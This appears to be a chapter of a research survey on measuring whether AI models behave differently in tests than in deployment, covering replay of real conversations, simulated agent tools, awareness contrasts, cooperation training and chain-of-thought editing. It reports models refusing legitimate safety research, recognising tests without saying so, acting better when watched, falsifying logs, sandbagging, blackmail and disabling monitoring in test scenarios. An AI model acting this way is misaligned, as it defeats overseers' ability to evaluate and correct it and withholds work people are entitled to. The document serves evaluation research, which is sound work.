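The model may still be able to distinguish replays from production despite the similar rates. The detector may flag about 5% of each for reasons unrelated to replay, while some other feature separates the two perfectly. None of the three measures examines the model's activations, so they could all miss a difference in unverbalized awareness. The results do show that replay removes the obvious signs of a test, which is a large improvement on the tests developers normally use.

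### Finding the source of the errors

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay software does not behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

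In the first ratio on the right, the model and the software are the same and only the prefixes change. In the second, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so the replay should reproduce the production rate, and any difference beyond chance comes from the replay conditions. The two errors can cancel, so if old prefixes halve the rate and the software doubles it, the forecast will match the production rate despite both errors.

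Most of the largest errors came from the replay conditions. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that runs it in production. They have since fixed this difference. With perfect software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The second ratio also compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, once with real users and once without. If a model recognised replays and behaved better in them, its replay rate would be lower than its production rate. A faulty browser tool could produce the same result for calculator hacking. An evaluator who finds such a shortfall therefore has to investigate both explanations, for instance by checking whether the shortfall persists after engineers have fixed the tools.

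### Applying replay to invariance training

To check whether invariance training worked, a developer can give the same deployment prefixes to the checkpoints from before and after the training. The prefixes must not have appeared in the training data. The developer also needs matched tests, which give both checkpoints the same tasks in a form recognisable as a test. One way to build them is to add signs of a test to each conversation. This preserves the task exactly, but the added signs may resemble those used in training. Another way is to rebuild each task in the company's usual test environment. This represents the company's real tests better but may lose some of the task's details.

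This gives four rates, as in this invented example:

| | Replay | Matched test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 points |
| After training | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.3 points |

The developer needs all four, because misbehaviour can fall without the gap closing, and a small gap after training may have been just as small before.

If the earlier checkpoint was deployed, the developer can also estimate the error introduced by the replay software. Suppose that checkpoint misbehaved in 5.0% of its real conversations and 4.0% of its replays of them. Replay then reproduces four-fifths of the misbehaviour. If the same proportion holds after training, the new checkpoint's true deployment rate is about 1.9%, and its gap is 0.7 points. With an equivalence margin of half a point, this correction changes the result from a pass to a fail, even before allowing for sampling error. But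 the proportion may differ between the checkpoints, particularly if the training changed how the model reacts to odd details in the replay.

Errors that affect both checkpoints alike mostly cancel when the developer compares one replay with another. In the OpenAI data, replay put harassment at 37.6 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the production rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both replay rates were far too low, by similar proportions. But the production rate rose by 13% while the replay rate fell slightly, so the errors did not cancel closely enough to detect a change of that size.

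### Why production rates before and after training mislead

Williams and colleagues found that releasing the trained checkpoint and checking whether misbehaviour in production falls would often be uninformative, because rates drift while the same model remains deployed. They compared the variation in weekly rates within each deployment with the change from one deployment to the next. For the median behaviour, the variation within a deployment was larger. The change between models was larger only for the behaviours that varied most.

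Some of this drift comes from users, whose requests change with school terms, news events and new features, and some comes from the company, which updates system prompts and other settings during a deployment. If misbehaviour falls from 4% to 3% in the month after a trained checkpoint goes live, any of these changes could be the reason. Users may also start bringing harder tasks to a better model, which could hide a real improvement.

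A company could avoid the problem by randomly assigning users to the two checkpoints during the same weeks. This would be a better comparison than replay in some respects, because the users and tools are real, but the company would knowingly give some people the worse model. It would also show only how training changed behaviour in deployment, so the company would still need tests on the same tasks to measure the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment.

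Drift also affects replay when it is used to forecast rates, because the prefixes come from an earlier period. OpenAI warned of this when it replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates for GPT-5.5, and noted that its own processing also changes over time. Using the most recent conversations probably helps. Drift affects a comparison of two checkpoints much less because both respond to the same prefixes, although the result still describes only that period's traffic.

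### Simulating tools for agents

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent reads files, runs commands and sends requests over a network, and the results depend on systems that have changed since the original session. Reconstructing those systems exactly as they were is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous, because the model is still being checked for harmful behavior and could delete data or leak secrets.

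Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model produce the tool results. In their experiment, GPT-5.5 replayed internal coding sessions that GPT-5.4 had originally carried out, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original session, so that an identical command could return the identical result. This also reproduces failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.
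- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands that needed no outside system.
- A searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real traffic, though OpenAI says they were only just within the error bars.

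This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic to a judge as capable as GPT-5.4. A stronger model might find signs that this judge missed, and the team had refined the simulator over eight rounds using judges of this kind. But the judge could compare the simulated ending with a real one, whereas an agent inside a replay sees only its own session.

A later replay suggests the problem returns with more capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge based on Sol mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra verbalized awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions.

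The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so some of the difference may be between models rather than between replay and real use. OpenAI considers the judge's score of 42.6% more informative for that reason. It also reports that reasoning about oversight was almost equally common in replays and in production. But the judge's score does not explain why Astra mentioned tests nearly 13 times as often as the models in the original sessions did. Comparing Astra's own sessions after deployment with its replays of them would help show how much of that gap comes from replay.

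In the main result, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring or deleting stored data without approval, and Sol received 73, a difference well beyond chance. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Astra may be better behaved, may reveal less in its reasoning, or may have behaved better because it more often suspected a test. The replay supports some combination of these explanations but doesn't show how much each contributed.

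### Separating the task from the environment

An agent may suspect a test because of its task or its environment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* isolates the effect of the environment by rerunning tasks from the institute's real Claude Code sessions in its test environment. To see the effect of the task, the researchers also used that environment to run invented scenarios in which the model could sabotage safety research.

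The institute built its environment on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another by simulating the user and the tools. To make the environment more realistic, the researchers inspected the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its tools and its handling of long conversations. They then showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test.

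On ordinary tasks from real use, the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance. This suggests that the environment contained few clues, though a model that reliably scored below 50% would be detecting a difference and misinterpreting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while each model judged reruns it had produced itself, so a model's own style could have helped or misled it.

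The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more reliably, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject. The environment was the same, so most of this recognition presumably came from the task. The implications for deployment are less clear. If companies start giving agents such work routinely, models should suspect a test there too, and the tests will remain informative. At present, such tasks are rare enough that a model may reasonably take them for tests, and nobody has a comparable set of real tasks.

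In the sabotage scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases. Anthropic had found similar rates for the two models in its own tests, so the rates evidently depend on the scenarios. They also depend on how evaluators count, because the model running the scenario could rewind the conversation and try again when the tested model became suspicious. Counting only the final version would hide the suspicion that caused the rewind, so the institute also reported the average over all versions.

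The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. A grader flagged some transcripts, but all the flagged transcripts that people reviewed were false alarms. The institute notes that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it, and these scenarios could not rule that out.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice during the institute's real work. In one case, a researcher had asked for help editing transcripts so that models would report being in deployment during a test. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that these refusals also happen outside tests.

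The institute used the matched transcripts to study recognition and did not compare misbehaviour in the two settings. The same design could measure the observation gap directly. An evaluator would rerun the sessions with the model that produced them, grade the originals and the reruns for the same unwanted behaviours, and subtract one rate from the other. Coding agents misreport their work often enough in ordinary use to make this practical, but sabotage would be far too rare to measure this way.

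### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot obtain a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The predicted rates of misbehavior differed from the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, only slightly better than chance.

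Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in replayed WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations could not have contained it. Old conversations can therefore reveal a flaw specific to a new model.

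Predictions were much worse for the six behaviours most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that, since the average error they report across all eight kinds of misalignment is only 3.6. The weakness is easy to explain, because the sampled conversations offer little opportunity to mislead anyone about a long piece of work. About two-thirds contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of only a greeting.

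Researchers can at least use the same public prefixes for models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of them to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri's invented scenarios, and the two sets of scores ranked those models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. GPT-5.4 may have favoured other OpenAI models, although an older OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

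The models' ranking would stay the same if every model misbehaved three times as often outside tests, so it doesn't show that they behave the same in tests as in realistic conversations. To estimate the gap, an outside researcher would have to run matched tests on the WildChat prefixes. The WildChat conversations have also been public for years, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. A model might also treat a familiar or visibly outdated conversation as a benchmark.

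### What replay cannot reach

OpenAI's form of replay covers one turn, which can be a long stretch of work for an agent but is a single message for a chatbot. A model would need several turns to draw a user gradually into dependence, or to gain someone's trust before exploiting it. Another model could play the user and continue the conversation, although its messages might be less convincing than a real person's. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That may be true for the behaviours they tracked, most of which a grader can recognise in one response, but not for slower forms of manipulation.

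Old prefixes will also contain few requests for things that earlier models could not do, such as making payments or managing other agents. The good forecasts for the GPT-5 series came from fairly similar chatbots, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that forecasts would be as good after a large change in what a model can do. This is a problem for invariance training, because new abilities may create the situations in which misbehaving unobserved would matter most.

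Finally, replay cannot reliably find very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Stratified sampling could improve the odds if the developer can predict which prefixes are risky. But if a model misbehaves only in response to a rare signal that it is safe to do so, the developer may have no way to predict this, and the signal may never appear in the replayed conversations.

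## Comparing transcripts that mention being tested with those that do not

Replay needs private conversations and, for agents, an elaborate simulation of their tools. An easier comparison uses only transcripts of tests. A language model's output varies from run to run, so it may mention that the scenario looks staged in one run of a test but not in another. The awareness contrast is the rate of an unwanted behaviour in transcripts that do not mention being tested minus its rate in those that do. If suspecting a test makes the model less likely to show the behaviour, the contrast should be positive.

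An evaluator who estimates the observation gap by comparing these two groups of transcripts treats the ones that don't mention being tested as stand-ins for deployment. The estimate can be wrong because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect the behaviour.

### Computing the contrast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of test prompts and sample several hundred responses to each, all from the same checkpoint with the same settings.
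2. Have a grader label whether each response, including its chain of thought, mentions that it might be a test.
3. Have a separate grader label the behaviour, preferably from the model's actions and final answer alone.
4. For each prompt, subtract the rate of the behaviour in the runs that mention a test from the rate in those that do not.
5. Average these differences over the prompts.

For prompt $i$, let $\bar y_{i0}$ be the rate of the behaviour in runs that do not mention a test and $\bar y_{i1}$ the rate in runs that do. With $k$ prompts that have runs of both kinds, the contrast is

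$$C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\bar y_{i0} - \bar y_{i1}\big).$$

Separate graders judge the behaviour and check for mentions of being tested. If one grader did both, a remark about being tested could influence its judgement of the behaviour, and the difference between the two groups of transcripts would partly reflect that bias.

One prompt gives only a rough estimate. Suppose 50 of 500 runs mention a test, and the model misbehaves in 5% of those and 20% of the other 450. The difference is 15 points, with a standard error of 3.6. Fifty such prompts would reduce the standard error to about half a point, but that figure covers only chance variation between runs. To generalise to other tests, the evaluator should also resample whole prompts, as in the cluster bootstrap described earlier.

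The average excludes prompts where every run mentions a test or none does, so the comparison provides no evidence about tests that the model always recognises.

The number of transcripts that mention being tested can depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Heidari and colleagues scored stated awareness from 0 to 3. Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored above 0 in 6.1% of its answers, but nearly all of those remarks were weak or ambiguous. Only 0.13% of answers contained explicit remarks, so including the rest makes the group about 47 times larger. Mentions can also be hard to recognize. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes how its reasoning model o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight during training. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them.

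An evaluator who compares checkpoints must also keep the grader the same. A reader of *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* suspected that a change of grader had contributed to a large jump in mentions of being tested between two stages of training. The author replied that the same grader had labelled all the stages and that a note to the contrary was out of date.

### Why the comparison has to stay within a prompt

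Skipping the fourth step and comparing two overall rates from the pooled runs can mislead. Suppose an evaluator runs an obvious test and a subtle one 1,000 times each. The obvious test gives the model little incentive to misbehave, and suspicion has no effect on its behaviour in either test.

| | Runs that mention a test | Misbehave | Runs that do not | Misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 800 | 16 (2%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
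| Subtle test | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| Pooled | 900 | 36 (4.0%) | 1,100 | 184 (16.7%) |

Pooling the two tests gives a contrast of 12.7 points, although the contrast within each test is zero, because most of the runs that mention being tested come from the prompt that rarely causes misbehaviour. If the more tempting test were the one easier to recognise as a test, pooling would push the contrast the other way and could hide a real effect.

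Published data show a milder version of this. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 responses from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led the model to mention testing. GPT-5-mini labelled awareness and refusal using separate prompts, and a further pass removed false alarms, such as responses where the model believed its task was to administer an evaluation. A person labelled 40 responses without seeing GPT-5-mini's labels and agreed with it on awareness in 90% of them.

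The unwanted behaviour here is compliance with the harmful request. Pooled over all prompts, the model complied in 65.3% of the runs that did not mention a test and in about 38% of those that did, a contrast of about 27 points. The contrast depended heavily on what the model thought the test was for. When it remarked that the user was testing its limits, it complied 20.2% of the time, a contrast of 45 points. When it thought the user was testing its abilities, such as following instructions, it complied 57.4% of the time, a contrast of only 8 points. A single contrast therefore averages over different suspicions, and training could change it just by changing how common each suspicion is.

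Weighting every prompt equally reduces the 45-point difference to about 35 points. The two averages still cover different sets of prompts, 55 in one and 49 in the other, because some prompts never produced a remark about testing limits, so this is not quite a within-prompt comparison.

### Why a within-prompt contrast can still mislead

Comparing runs of the same prompt removes differences between tasks, but remarks about being tested are not randomly assigned to runs. The same line of reasoning may produce both the remark and the good behaviour.

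Suppose that a coding agent reads the files carefully in half of its 1,000 runs. In the careful runs, it mentions a test 40% of the time, because it notices odd details, and cheats 5% of the time, because it also finds the honest solution. In the hasty runs, it mentions a test 5% of the time and cheats 25% of the time. Within each group, the agent cheats at the same rate whether or not it mentions a test. Yet overall it cheats in about 7% of the 225 runs that mention a test, compared with 17% of the other 775. This 10-point gap comes entirely from how carefully the agent reads the files, and suspicion of being tested contributes nothing to it.

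The comparison can also be biased in the opposite direction, because a model that is planning to cheat has a reason to wonder who is checking. In one of OpenAI's tests, which asks for an impossible coding task, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Such remarks are more common in transcripts with misbehaviour, so they lower the contrast even if worry about being caught deters some cheating.

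Evaluators can exclude remarks about being tested that come after the misbehaviour, since these cannot have caused it. Matching runs by how their reasoning began may also help. Matching by the total length of the reasoning is riskier, because suspicion of a test may itself lengthen the reasoning. Matching also cannot rule out that something that does not appear in the transcript caused both the remark and the behaviour.

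Some evidence from one model suggests that mentions of testing and refusals of harmful requests share a cause. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model. They looked for neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. When they held thousands of these neurons at their ordinary average activity, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and also refused fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell even in runs that never mentioned a test, and the mentions themselves accounted for only 4–10% of the decrease. About half of the decrease came from reducing the neurons' direct push towards refusal.

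In that model, comparing transcripts with and without the remarks would therefore greatly overstate the remarks' effect. The result suggests that the remark is mostly a by-product of whatever drives the refusal, and Zhuang and Aranguri likewise describe the link in their unaltered runs as correlative. The result doesn't show that recognising a test has no effect, because the intervention also lowered an internal measure of unverbalized awareness.

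### Cooperation training measured by the contrast

*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* (2026) makes the most direct use of this contrast to judge invariance training. The researchers fine-tuned models on documents about an AI system that cooperates with its evaluators. For comparison, they trained other copies on documents about unrelated facts, and they also tried putting the idea of cooperation in the system prompt.

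Their "eval gaming gap" is the rate of misbehaviour in runs that mention a test minus the rate in runs that do not, which is the awareness contrast with its sign reversed. All their published gaps are positive, including one for a behaviour that the model had learned to show less when it suspected a test, which would be expected to give a negative gap. The published figures are therefore probably absolute values.

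Two of the settings use a model organism that other researchers had built from Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. It writes Python type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a function handles) when it believes it is being evaluated, and it uses emoji with real users but not with evaluators. The other settings below look at harmful actions in Agentic Misalignment, a set of scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. All figures are in percentage points.

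| Model and behaviour | No intervention | Unrelated documents | Cooperation documents | Cooperation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron organism, type hints | 51.5 | 40.2 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| Nemotron organism, emoji | 47.8 | 60.1 | 5.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, harmful action | – | 5.0 | 0.3 | – |
| GLM-5, harmful action | 18.9 | – | – | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.1, harmful action | 8.9 | – | – | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4, harmful action | 47.2 | – | – | 14.9 |

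The researchers report that cooperation training closed the gap by 70–100% in five of eight settings, though the paper's abstract says five of seven. In the two settings where the abstract reports failure, cooperation training did about as well as training on unrelated documents or prompting for cooperation. The researchers do not know whether it failed there because of how they implemented the idea, how they measured it, or a limit of the idea itself.

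The results for the Nemotron organism are strong, because the change is far larger than the one from unrelated documents. But the measure is unstable, since training on irrelevant facts lowered one gap by 11 points and raised the other by 12. The gap for GPT-4.1-mini changed much less, from 5.0 to 0.3. Training that model on documents about wanting to sabotage evaluations produced a gap of 15.5, however, so the content of the documents seems to matter.

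The prompting results are mixed. With the prompt for cooperation, nearly a third of the gap remained on Opus 4. The prompt *against* cooperation left most of the gap in place on GLM-5 and Opus 4, but on GLM-5.1 it reduced the gap to 0.5, almost as far as the prompt for cooperation did. The message about cooperating is therefore unlikely to explain the reduction on GLM-5.1. A prompt that discusses evaluations may change how often a model mentions them, and therefore which runs fall into each group.

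These results do not establish equivalence, because the 95% interval for the type-hint gap after cooperation training reaches 13.1 points, more than most evaluators would count as no gap. The researchers call stated awareness an imperfect measure that is good enough for a first look, and they want to repeat the work on more realistic model organisms.

### When training silences the signal

Training can shrink the contrast by making the model stop mentioning tests. Suppose that in half of 1,000 runs of one test, the model recognises the test, says so, and misbehaves 5% of the time. In the other half it doesn't suspect a test and misbehaves 25% of the time, so the contrast is 20 percentage points.

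Now suppose that training doesn't change how often the model recognises a test or how it behaves, but the model stops mentioning the test in 90% of the runs where it recognises one. Only 50 runs still contain a remark, and the model still misbehaves in 5% of them. The group without a remark now has 950 runs: 500 in which the model doesn't recognise the test, with 125 cases of misbehaviour, and 450 in which it recognises the test but doesn't mention it, with 22.5. The misbehaviour rate in this group is 15.5%, so the contrast has fallen from 20 to 10.5 points. An evaluator who looked only at the contrast would report that training had closed nearly half of the gap.

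In general, let $s$ be the share of runs without a remark in which the model has nevertheless recognised the test. If the silent runs behave like the ones with a remark, the measured contrast is

$$C = (1-s)(r_u - r_a),$$

where $r_u$ and $r_a$ are the rates of misbehaviour when the model is unaware and aware. In the example, $s$ is 450/950, or 47%. If the model recognises the test in every run and mentions it in a few, $s$ is 1 and the contrast is zero, however much better the model behaves because of the test. The measure is at its most reassuring exactly when recognition is complete.

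The other published rates can help show whether the contrast shrank because the model behaves more consistently or only because it remarks on being tested less often. In the example, the share of runs with a remark falls from 50% to 5%, while the overall rate of misbehaviour stays at 15%. The contrast would also be 10.5 points if the model began to misbehave in 14.5% of the runs where it recognises the test, but then half of the runs would still contain a remark and overall misbehaviour would rise to almost 20%. An evaluator should therefore report the share of runs with a remark, the rate of misbehaviour in each group and the overall rate, before and after training. This check is weaker if the training also changes how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

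Some of the cooperation researchers' findings do point to success. They say that misbehaviour in the runs that mention a test tended to move towards the rate in the other runs. That would not happen if the model had only stopped mentioning tests, provided the runs that went silent were a random selection. The organism's type hints offer a further check, since a model that had only stopped mentioning tests would write as many of them in tests as before.

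A model could plausibly recognise a test without mentioning it. BCT reduced mentions of a cue in the sycophancy experiments, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, deliberately trained a model to stay silent. They taught Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognises a test, and to leave both the test and the sign out of its reasoning. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the original model remarked that it was looking at a test question in 34.5% of responses. The trained model did so in 17.0%, yet it printed the sign in 99.7%. Because they had taught the model to print the sign, the experiment shows that a signal of recognition can persist when such remarks fall by about half, but not that ordinary invariance training would have this effect.

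### Recognition without remarks in released models

Results from two successive Claude models show that how often a model mentions being tested can differ greatly from how well it recognizes a test. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days in scenarios where it could sabotage safety research, and compared it with Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports the institute's figures.

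| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Calls a single test a test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test from a pair of transcripts | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 appears much less aware of being tested than its predecessor when judged by its remarks, but much more aware when judged by its answers to a direct question. Anthropic concluded from these results and its own that the model is good at telling tests from deployment but "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

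Taken at face value, the figures would make the contrast very unreliable. If Opus 4.6 recognises 45.5% of tests but mentions only 2.3%, then it recognised the test in about 44% of the runs where it made no remark. For Opus 4.5 the share is under 2%. If aware and unaware runs truly differed by 20 points in both models, the contrast would be nearly 20 points for Opus 4.5 and 11 for Opus 4.6.

These figures may overstate how often the model recognizes a test. A model that had become more likely to answer "test" to anything would also score higher on the direct question, and the 45.5% has no accompanying false-alarm rate for real conversations. Choosing between two transcripts avoids that problem, and accuracy on that task rose only from 72% to 80%. Asking the model may also make it suspect a test when it had not done so while working.

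The choice of question also matters. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts to 12 models and asked each whether the conversations came from a test. Questions that worked well for one model could perform near chance on another, and using one fixed set for all models lowered measured recognition by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores also depended on which model had written the deployment transcripts, which accounted for 11% of the variation. All 12 models found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like deployment. Part of a rise between two models could therefore come from the measurement, but that seems unlikely to explain why remarks and answers moved in opposite directions.

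How often a model mentions being tested can also vary between sets of scenarios. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to judge an early version of this same Opus 4.6 because it mentioned testing so often in Apollo's scenarios. It did so in only 2.3% of the institute's.

OpenAI met the same ambiguity when training o3. One of its tests, Log Falsification, has the model record values that exceed a required limit and gives it reasons to falsify the log. OpenAI compared a checkpoint from late in capabilities training with the version it deployed after safety training. The share of runs in which the model reasoned about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons or to leave this reasoning unstated. OpenAI wrote that it could not yet tell which, but was working on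 a way to find out.

Comparing misbehaviour rates in runs with and without reasoning about oversight could not have settled the matter, even though the model's behaviour in the test changed almost completely after the later training. Before that training, nearly every run ended in misbehaviour, so the difference between the two groups was small. If the percentages for oversight reasoning and misbehaviour describe the same runs, the difference must have been between −11 and +9 points, however many runs had both. After the training, 1,000 runs would contain about 27 with reasoning about oversight and 7 with misbehaviour. At that overall rate, one would expect 0.2 cases of misbehaviour among the 27, which is too few to estimate the difference usefully.

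The two rates do not always fall together. In the impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight fell only slightly between the same two versions of o3, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A fall in reasoning about oversight on one test is therefore a poor guide to the effects of training on other tests.

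### Too few remarks to compare

Even where a model's remarks about being tested are a good indicator of whether it recognizes a test, there may be too few of them for a comparison. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models it surveyed almost never said they were being tested in agentic misalignment scenarios. In the data from Heidari and colleagues, the Nemotron model's answers scored above 0 for such remarks only 0.17% of the time. At that rate, collecting 50 runs with a remark would take about 29,000 samples. Models that do not write out their reasoning are also poor subjects, since they mention tests in under 1% of runs, according to a finding cited by Li and colleagues.

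This comparison is much harder to make with production traffic. GPT-5.2 verbalized awareness in 0.018% of the production conversations described earlier, so a million of them would yield about 180. If the model lies about its tools in 0.2% of conversations, the expected number of lies among those 180 is 0.36. The most likely number is zero, whether or not suspicion deters lying. The awareness grader would also have to be extremely accurate. Even with a specificity of 99.99%, it would wrongly flag about 100 conversations in addition to the 180 real cases.

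The few remarks that appear in real traffic may also mean something different from those in tests. OpenAI sampled its traffic, had people check the flagged cases of reasoning about oversight, and confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT responses. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of being in deployment.

Each production conversation also happens only once, so there is no second run of the same prompt to compare it with. An evaluator could replay each of the 180 conversations 500 times, which would take only 90,000 responses and allow within-prompt comparisons on real users' requests. But these would be the rare real requests that look like tests, and suspicion may affect the model differently on them than in the sabotage and blackmail scenarios, where developers most want to know its effect.

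## Editing the model's reasoning to add or remove the belief that it is tested

In the awareness contrast, the model determines which transcripts mention a test, so whatever prompts the remark may also be what changes the behaviour. Editing the chain of thought lets the evaluator decide instead. It is a counterfactual probe with four steps:

1. Stop the reasoning of an existing transcript at a chosen sentence and discard everything after it.
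2. Delete, replace or insert a statement about being tested.
3. Have the model continue many times from the edited text and many times from the unedited text.
4. Compare how often the unwanted behaviour follows.

The prompt and the earlier reasoning are the same in both versions, so any difference beyond chance comes from the edit. The evaluator must be able to write into the model's reasoning, which is easy for the developer and for anyone using a model with public weights, but many closed models don't allow it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead wrote mock reasoning into the visible answer, which they consider an imperfect substitute.

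### Where to cut and what to write

To delete a statement, the evaluator cuts the reasoning just before the model first mentions a test and removes everything after it, because a later sentence such as "even if it's a test, I should be careful" would reveal the deleted thought. An insertion has no natural position, so Zhuang and Aranguri picked a sentence boundary at random. This keeps the evaluator from favouring moments when the model was undecided, but some of those cuts will come after the model has mostly decided. An early cut gives the edit more time to affect the decision, but it also gives the model more time to bring back a deleted thought.

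The wording of an insertion matters a great deal. Zhuang and Aranguri used 52 prompts from FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests written in the style of jailbreaks. For each prompt they took one transcript in which Qwen3-32B had not mentioned a test, replaced a sentence of its reasoning, and sampled 50 continuations. Every replacement began "Wait, the user might be testing". These are five of the twelve endings:

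| Ending of the inserted sentence | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
| "me" | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | 60.4% |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | 68.5% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

The ending with the strongest effect also mentions refusing, so it may work by reminding the model that it can refuse rather than by suggesting a test. An evaluator could check this with an ending that mentions refusing but not testing, such as "Wait, the user might be asking about my ability to refuse".

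It is harder to write a natural sentence expressing the belief that the model is not being tested. A commenter on Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* pointed out that models rarely state clearly that they are in deployment. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, sometimes writes that a request is genuine, but usually after expressing doubt about it. Inserting a sentence that says the conversation is real may therefore prompt the model to consider whether it is being tested.

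The evaluator can also insert either foreign text or the model's own. Foreign text includes sentences written by a person, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. To get the model's own text, the evaluator samples many possible next sentences at the cut and keeps one with the intended meaning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared the two by inserting doubts, ethical considerations and other thoughts that might deter a model from blackmailing someone or exposing private information. Foreign sentences changed the outcome very little on average, whereas the model's own sentences had much larger effects and for some targets eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the surrounding reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

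The model's own text is therefore the better choice when it exists. But if the model almost never mentions tests, there will be few sentences to choose from, and invariance training may make them even rarer.

### Placebo edits

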